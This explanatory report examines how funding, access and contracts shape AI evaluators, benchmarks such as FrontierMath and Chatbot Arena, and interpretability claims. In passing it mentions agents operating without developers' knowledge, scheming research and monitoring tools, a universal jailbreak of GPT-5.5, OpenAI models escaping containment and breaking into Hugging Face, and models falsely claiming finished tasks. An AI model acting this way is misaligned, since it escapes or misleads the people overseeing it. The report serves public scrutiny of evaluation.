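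METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect. NPR reports that under a recently adopted policy, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias" when it staffs a project. A researcher with a conflict may therefore still work on an evaluation if METR needs her skills enough.

Under its confidentiality policy, METR tells staff not to comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to some ability, except in official communications. This is sensible because a casual remark could reveal what an unreleased model can do. But it also leaves an employee who thinks an official report was too gentle with little freedom to say why.

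### METR's early agreements

In an early statement about its role, METR described its first tests of unreleased models as pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments of access.

By October 2025, METR was doing something closer to an audit. Anthropic had argued in a report that two of its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to say publicly whether the redactions were justified. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that on balance they were. The redacted passages covered matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data, which would plausibly help competitors. Readers still could not see these passages, but an outside organization had told them what kind of information was missing.

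METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of questions. Anthropic also revised its report while METR's review of it went through several drafts. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final one listed 3 and 9. The revisions presumably improved Anthropic's report, but someone who counts the criticisms in the published review will underestimate how many problems METR found. METR disclosed the earlier numbers in a footnote.

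### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without their developers' knowledge. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes the terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and told METR how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

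No company had a right to approve the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, and it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

A company could withdraw for any reason until it had approved some of its information for publication, and METR would then not reveal that it had taken part. A company could also redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR noted this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

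The silent exit is probably the more serious weakness. METR wrote the private reports before it asked for approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then left. As in Dye's model, readers cannot tell whether silence hides bad news or has an innocent explanation. METR's website lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but Amazon isn't in the public report. The website may well be referring to other work, but readers can't find out because the exit clause lets companies leave silently. All four companies in the report stayed to the end, though each could still have used the threat of leaving to get a gentler assessment.

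METR says that its need for strong working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

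METR still stands by its conclusions. It describes the pilot as a step towards a kind of assessment that others could repeat, and says it was never meant to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

A commenter on METR's online summary drew the harsher lesson that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The advocacy group Secure AI Now welcomed the report in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* and argued that Congress should make such evaluations compulsory. METR's account of the pilot largely supports both views.

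The omitted claims are less damning than they may sound, since any careful editor would cut a remark that is both weakly supported and irrelevant. It matters more whether METR was equally strict about flattering remarks, but it describes the test only for unflattering ones. If METR kept weak praise and cut weak criticism, the report would favour the companies even if every sentence were true. Avoiding comparisons probably deprived readers of more. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first would want to know which of the four did worst, and few outsiders besides METR have seen enough to say.

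These better terms did not become METR's standard. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) stated at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each METR report to learn who had final approval.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI describes its usual terms for outside evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all of them compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy.

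OpenAI also published illustrative excerpts from its contracts. Under one excerpt, an evaluator may use its work in research publications if the purpose is non-commercial, the publication discloses no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. The evaluator must therefore keep its own findings about an unreleased model confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. The terms of the agreement are also confidential under another clause.

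The approval clause does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. OpenAI may well object only to leaks and mistakes, as its post implies, but the clause would also let it block a report that is merely embarrassing. This amounts to full editorial control, and the wording is clearer than in many of the drug trial plans that Kasenda and colleagues examined.

One excerpt softens this by ending the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and by letting researchers publish non-commercial work based on a version OpenAI has released publicly. An evaluator with that contract could repeat its tests after the launch and report the results freely. This would not help with its most sensitive findings, because OpenAI gives some evaluators access to a model's unedited reasoning or to versions without the usual safeguards, and the public never gets either.

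Paying an evaluator the same fee whatever the result removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings. But the evaluator can still hope that favorable findings will win it another contract, much as an auditor in Gujarat could profit from a reputation for leniency.

OpenAI has since agreed to somewhat better terms. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce for assessments with access to some of its internal resources. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms Apollo announced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These rules fix much of what was wrong with the 2025 approval clause, because they forbid the most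 worrying reason for refusing approval and let readers see where something is missing.

Under a third rule, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a safety test, Apollo could use her account as a lead but could not report it without OpenAI's confirmation or other proof. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes a whistleblower's evidence harder to use.

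The other agreements are narrower in some ways. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the first phase covers a single large training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of that promise. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

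### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own ("scheming"), asks for the payments that METR refuses. It started in 2023 as a non-profit project with a grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its evaluations to grow faster than a non-profit could manage. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round, and philanthropists still fund part of its research and its governance work.

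Apollo Research generally asks the companies that commission its evaluations to pay the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like other established industries, and that evaluators deserve fair pay until a better system exists. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and any grant or investment from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Nobody with a financial interest in a company may work on that company's evaluation. This rule is stricter than METR's practice of weighing skills against bias, but it covers only financial interests.

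The investors' money pays for a new line of business. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* advertises Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo said in January that it would look for its first customers among companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. It evaluates some of those companies. Apollo therefore has a reason to avoid offending developers that might buy the tool, but it will also sell more copies if people are afraid of scheming. The conflict-of-interest rules it published two months before the change cover grants and investments but do not mention product sales.

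Apollo reserved one of the three seats on its board for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. Mission directors will therefore hold a third of the votes, so they can object but can't win a vote on their own. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He may well resist pressure from investors, but he is less likely to notice if Apollo exaggerates the danger, since he has publicly predicted that AI could soon bring catastrophe.

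### The UK AI Security Institute and paid firms

Britain's AI Security Institute is funded by the state, so it doesn't need fees or donors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release, and named the British institute and its American counterpart among its partners. But developers give the institute this access voluntarily.

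Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that, after six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that got the model to ignore its safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and other outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Public money protected the institute's budget, but the institute had no power to delay a launch until it had finished testing.

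A regulator could have such a power. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, expected that in August 2026 the European AI Office would become the first regulator with binding authority over the most advanced AI. But NPR found that even in Europe, the law recommends outside evaluation and does not require it.

Ordinary commercial firms have also entered the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly because it considers it urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Another part of Accenture already works with Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address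 this relationship.

The conflict of interest may go beyond the fee. If Faculty published a damaging report, Accenture could lose the evaluation contract and find it harder to sell Anthropic's tools to its clients. Yet Faculty has broader access than OpenAI gave METR, Apollo and the other two evaluators two months later. A developer may be more willing to share its files with a firm that has a lot to lose by upsetting it.

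| Evaluator | Main income | What it gets from developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free tokens, unreleased models, internal information | Some developers can approve or redact what it publishes |
| Apollo Research | Investors, fees and some philanthropy | Fees, unreleased models, internal information | Developers may also be customers for its product |
| UK AI Security Institute | The state | Early access to models | Cannot insist on testing the final version |
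| Faculty (Accenture) | Fees from Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Its parent company promotes Anthropic's tools |

### Dependence on access

METR refuses company money, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence also depends on what happens to an auditor after an unfavourable report. An evaluator can replace a lost donor more easily than lost access to OpenAI's unreleased models, which only OpenAI can provide.

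The companies also control the timetable. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got only four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary reporting standard that suggests independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days. When a developer shortens a test this way, the evaluator may not have time to find problems the developer would want to suppress.

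Employees can also become reluctant to talk to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators who rely on employees to tell them where to look will learn less if those employees are nervous.

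Evaluators have criticised the companies and kept their access. OpenAI still let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol after METR published its note on the limits of the pilot. That summer METR helped to investigate, without payment, how OpenAI's models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR in November. METR has also continued to review Anthropic's risk reports. If companies routinely punished criticism by cutting off access, METR would probably have lost some of its access by now.

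This record is evidence against the crudest form of the objection, but it cannot show what METR would have written if it had not needed the companies. METR says it sometimes held back before anyone had threatened it, and companies have no need to punish an evaluator that already avoids disputes it thinks aren't worth having.

The companies need evaluators too, which gives the evaluators some leverage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named METR as a suitable outside evaluator when he called for slower AI development in September, and he would find it awkward to shut METR out a few months later. Later that month six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but they can choose which one. If METR insists on better terms, a company can keep its pledge by hiring someone less demanding, as in Lerner and Tirole's model of forum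 shopping. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change this.

### Donors and social ties

METR's critics also object to its donors. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports criticism of METR's closeness to the big AI companies and says that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* lists Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among these funders. It adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its CEO, Dario Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's founders. Xataka acknowledges that this does not mean the Amodeis fund METR.

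A donor who is afraid of AI has no product to sell, but might lose interest in an evaluator that kept finding nothing to worry about. Such a donor has a stake in the findings, which METR's bar on company money does not address. METR replies that it relies on a wide range of independent donors. The Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts support many causes besides AI, but it is hard to judge how much they balance the other donors without knowing how much each donor gave.

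Evaluators' social ties to AI companies are at least as close as their financial ones. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Joe Benton had just joined from Anthropic when Xataka wrote about METR. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sits on Apollo's board and leads a group whose forecasts rely heavily on METR's measurements. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field, which grew up largely outside universities, may have lost some of their strengths along with their faults.

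METR defends hiring people who might otherwise work for the AI companies, saying it needs them because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, similarly told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it have probably crossed paths with the companies' staff during their careers. The Health Effects Institute could turn away applicants with close ties to the original researchers because thirteen teams wanted to reanalyse the air pollution studies. NPR cites an estimate that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, suggests bringing in academics, government agencies and civil society groups, which would at least widen the choice of evaluators.

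Anxious donors encourage alarm and friendly relations with developers encourage leniency, but these influences probably affect different parts of a report rather than cancelling each other out. Donors have most influence over which dangers an evaluator studies, while friendships and access matter most when it decides how bluntly to criticise a particular company. An evaluator under both influences could end up too worried about AI in general and too polite about each developer. METR's decision not to compare companies in a report about agents escaping control would fit this pattern, although METR's concern for its working relationships is enough to explain it.

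Not all of METR's findings are alarming. In its 2025 review, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, though a sceptic could attribute that to friendliness towards Anthropic. It is harder to attribute the result of METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down to such friendliness. But METR did not need any company's secrets for that trial, so it is weak evidence of how METR behaves when it needs them.

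## AI benchmarks paid for or influenced by the companies they rank

A benchmark gives each AI model a single score that its maker can advertise, while an evaluator's report on an AI company can take hours to read. Companies therefore care a lot about benchmarks, and some pay for the tests or buy services from the people who run them. Disputes over the mathematics test FrontierMath and the public ranking Chatbot Arena show how such ties can put a score in doubt even if nobody falsified it.

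### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, which were new and unpublished so that they could not have been in any AI model's training data. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the best models at the time solved about 2%.

On December 20 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems, and used the result in its marketing. The same day Epoch posted a new version of its paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. Until then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the public had not known of any connection between the two, and neither had many of the mathematicians.

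*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI, which funded the benchmark. Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical help. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked for this before the benchmark's November launch but got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement.

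Epoch AI has given two accounts of what the contract barred it from telling the mathematicians. In January 2025 its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). Epoch later stated that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming OpenAI. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor about the sponsorship from the start, and its failure to do so was more its own fault than OpenAI's.

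### Disclosure, ownership and access to answers

Late disclosure, OpenAI's ownership of the test and its access to the answers do different kinds of harm, though critics tended to treat them as a single scandal.

The late disclosure mainly wronged the contributors, some of whom might have refused to work for OpenAI. It also misled readers for about six weeks, though it could not change anyone's score.

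Because OpenAI owns the problems, rival companies can't study them and outside mathematicians can't check the answer key without its permission. But owning the problems did not allow OpenAI to suppress a bad result, since Epoch was free to publish whatever scores it found.

Access to the answers is the most serious of these faults for judging how good o3 was, because a company that has the solutions can train a model on them. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to do this. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it used its access in training o3, so the public assurance came from Epoch, which had no way to check it.

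Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could have used the problems to compare versions of a model during development and keep whichever did best. Suppose ten versions would each solve 20% of such problems on average. On a set of 250, the luckiest of the ten might score about 24%, or less if the versions tend to solve the same problems. That would inflate the score, but it could not explain a jump from 2% to 25%.

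### Later tests and the 2026 audit

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score of 25% but Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. When outsiders tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public, it scored about 10%. Posts collected by Lightnews suggest that the earlier figure came from an internal version that used more computing power. This is plausible, so the lower score neither confirms nor refutes the higher one. By March 2025 the holdout had 53 problems, and Britain's AI Security Institute had replaced OpenAI, which paid for the test, as the funder of Epoch's evaluations.

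A better check is to compare a model's success on problems that OpenAI can see with its success on the rest. This is possible with the hardest part of the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems Epoch uses for testing, along with their solutions, and Epoch keeps the other 20 private. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, we would expect four or five of the eight to come from OpenAI's 28, but seven or more would still come from them by chance about 7% of the time. A holdout this small can reveal wholesale memorisation of the answers, but it will often miss a modest advantage.

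The largest known fault in FrontierMath was the number of errors in its problems, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's access. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the number remaining at 338.

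Epoch lists the FrontierMath audit among its engagements for OpenAI, so a company with models in the ranking helped to pay for corrections to the answer key. The corrections could have favoured OpenAI if the reviewers had looked hardest at questions where its models' answers had been marked wrong. But Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, which is some evidence that they did not favour OpenAI.

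Secrecy made the errors in FrontierMath harder to find. Herndon found the mistakes in Reinhart and Rogoff's debt study because he could get their spreadsheet, but hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could see the FrontierMath problems. For a year and a half, a model could be marked wrong for solving a faulty problem correctly, and its developer's competitors had no way to notice.

### Epoch AI's present policies

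After the dispute, Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell contributors about both before they start work. It now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. These steps address the late disclosure but do not change who owns the problems.

Epoch AI also lists its donors and clients, with amounts for nearly all of the donations. It depends heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving (known as Open Philanthropy until 2025), which has given about $48 million since 2022, out of roughly $50 million in listed donations with a stated amount. A $22.7 million grant in October 2026 makes up nearly half of the foundation's giving to Epoch. Coefficient Giving has no model on the leaderboard, so its money should make it easier for Epoch to build a test without a developer's help. But a donor this large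 would be very hard to replace, and it could influence which subjects Epoch studies without asking for a change to any report.

The client list has no amounts, so a reader can't compare OpenAI's fees with the donations. It does show that Epoch continued to work for OpenAI. In 2026, besides the audit, Epoch worked on a program that checks answers for a new benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its problems are unsolved, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see. The same year, Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had Epoch evaluate a DeepMind system on FrontierMath, which suggests that DeepMind does not consider the test rigged.

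Epoch sensibly asks about editorial independence before it takes on a partner, but this would not have prevented most of the trouble with FrontierMath, where Epoch already controlled the scores. OpenAI controlled access to the problems and the announcement of its own role. A promise of editorial independence protects readers better if it also covers the acknowledgements.

Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, and as an organisation it takes no position on whether AI progress is good. For example, it will estimate how many developers a proposed rule would affect, but will not say whether to adopt it. Its staff still have their own opinions, which Epoch describes as split. The Health Effects Institute also does not recommend policies.

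Epoch's semiconductor and AI stocks are harder to defend. They are part of a diversified portfolio, and Epoch argues that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but Epoch also publishes data on AI progress and computing power, and its clients have included the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. If investors act on its findings, an optimistic report could raise the value of its shares. The effect is probably tiny for a broad portfolio, and Epoch could let readers judge by publishing the size of its holdings.

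### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, without an answer key. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

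In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model under false names and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

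Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which builds AI models and competes in the same ranking. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. The Cohere researchers have an interest in showing that larger rivals had an unfair advantage, but their co-authors at several universities and the Allen Institute for AI have less of a stake in this, and much of the data was public.

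Private testing can raise a published score through luck, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues simulated this but reported inconsistent gains, of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 from testing twenty in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assume the versions differ, and that they had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Arena estimated that a developer testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in after the release.

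The researchers also ran a test on the real site, entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. This supports Arena's objection that the result is ordinary noise, but also the researchers' point, because a developer that can enter a model twice and keep the higher score benefits from that noise.

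They then entered two versions of a larger model, which Cohere had considered about equally good. These scored 1,097 and 1,059. Chance would produce that gap only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably preferred one of them. New votes after a release correct for luck, but not for a company choosing the version that voters liked in private testing, since voters will still like it after the release.

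Arena considers that a benefit. It argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any substantial gain has to come from a better model. This argument holds if voters' taste is a good guide to quality. But if a developer has 27 versions of similar ability and releases the one voters happen to like, its rank will rise without the model improving at anything else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper about evaluators that hide part of their process, warns that models may adapt too closely to the formats and subjects popular with Arena's users.

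### The dispute over Arena's data

Developers also receive users' requests from the contests and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%.

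To test how much the data helped, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the site, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The researchers point out that its results correlate almost perfectly with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing many models and might not hold for one trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that such training helps on questions of this type, but weaker evidence of how far it would raise a model in the real ranking.

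Some of the disagreement was about what counts as an open model. Arena complained that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. In the paper, 8.9% is the share of models whose developers release everything needed to rebuild them. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. Arena says it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in early 2025, counting image models. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that only some developers seem to have known they could test many versions at once. Even if the policy was open to every developer, it still favoured companies with dozens of versions to enter.

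In its first response, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote that he was disappointed because this response skipped over a point in the paper. Arena's rule stops a company from advertising an unreleased model's score, but the company can still look at 27 scores before it decides which model to release.

### Arena's later rules and its customers

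Arena promised several changes, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gives the rules as of April 2026. The researchers had made five recommendations.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer sees private results, and it may withdraw a version during testing |
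| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Any developer may test several, within Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Pair models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances for public models, with more contests for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena now also marks a score as preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release, and keeps the mark until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants an early score for a model it is about to release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it isn't, Arena removes the model until it has been retested. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but a developer can still test as many versions as Arena can handle without disclosing the ones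 it doesn't release, which is the practice Singh and colleagues objected to most.

Arena has become a company whose customers include the developers it ranks. It began selling evaluations in September 2025. When the company, then called LMArena, announced a $150 million investment at a $1.7 billion valuation, it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it worked with (LMArena, 2026). Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports that annualised revenue passed $100 million within eight months of the launch. Investors put in another $200 million in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

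This comes close to the position of S&P after 1974, when it began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated. An important difference is that S&P's analysts decided each rating, whereas Arena's scores come from the votes of millions of visitors, so its staff can't just give a customer a better score. But the staff do decide how often each model appears, how many private versions a developer may test and when to retire a model, all of which can affect the ranking. Arena has released its ranking code but only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the method more easily than a particular result.

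Several OpenAI models topped the first ranking in Arena's new "alignment" category, which covers faults such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. There is no evidence that OpenAI's fees influenced the ranking, but a competitor that suspected they did would need the full voting data to find out.

### Keeping test questions from developers

Holdout sets are the simplest technical remedy, but their secrecy is harder to guarantee once they have been used. Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send its questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. Epoch's original plan for FrontierMath had a further weakness, because OpenAI would see the 50 holdout questions and could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

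In sequestered testing, a third party holds the questions and runs the models itself. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, launched a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation, in July. Organisations submit a dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty. It promises to protect the data and models under the government's rules for sensitive but unclassified information.

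The programme is still very small. It started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and results from a single model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, and warns in its *FAQs* against expecting results so far to carry over to other data. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can stay away. Still, neither the data owners nor the developers run the tests, a safeguard that FrontierMath and tests run on a developer's own servers lack.

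Developers may not want to hand their best models to anyone, including a government. A pilot in August 2026 tried to hide the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how AVERI, the non-profit institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused safety questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

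The pilot used a secure enclave, hardware that keeps its working memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Google and AVERI first approved the programs that would run inside. The hardware produced a signed record of the programs it had loaded, so each side could confirm that the other had not swapped in something else. Google sent in the encrypted model, and AVERI sent in the encrypted questions. The model answered them inside the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

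The hard part was approving the programs, because Google's code for running the model contains trade secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, let Google black out parts of the code but restricted those parts to a list of permitted operations, none of which can send data over a network. An evaluator can then accept code it can't read, knowing that the code can't leak the questions.

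The pilot did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code was too complicated to break down in this way, so AVERI agreed to run it without a complete inspection. Google's own services also signed and checked the record of what the enclave had loaded, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Flash-Lite, a small model chosen partly because it fits on one chip, is much easier to test like this than a leading model that needs many chips. According to figures from the chipmaker Nvidia, the encryption itself should slow the computation by less than 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code.

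AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but, much like METR, accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. It gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model. The partners had set out to test the method, so Google was not hiding a bad result. But the enclave didn't give the public a right to see a score, just as Chatbot Arena's users have no right to see the scores of the versions that Meta didn't release.

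## Interpretability research by companies, start-ups and non-profits

Interpretability researchers make claims about what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. These claims are much harder for outsiders to check than benchmark results, which anyone with the answer key can verify. Outsiders need the model's weights, the numbers it consists of, which the leading companies keep secret for their best models. There is also no answer key, because nobody designed the mechanisms that training produces. And a large model contains so many internal patterns that a team can nearly always find a few striking ones to show.

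Interpretability researchers disagree on what counts as success. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between a "pragmatic" camp, which judges methods by whether they help with measurable safety tasks, and an "ambitious" camp, which wants to understand the whole network from the bottom up. Because a method can do well by only one of these standards, its inventors have some freedom to choose the one that favors it.

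### A label that fits the examples

A model converts each word of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses this list as a mixture of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for features that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best features responded to question marks, though anyone who saw only the examples might have labelled it "harmless request". It separated the two sets because the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions.

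Rephrasing a harmful instruction as a question would expose the mistake. A causal test goes further and changes the activations. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. If the model uses this feature to recognise harmless requests, forcing the feature on should make it comply with many of the 95. If it still refuses nearly all of them, the label is wrong about what the feature does, even if it fits the texts well.

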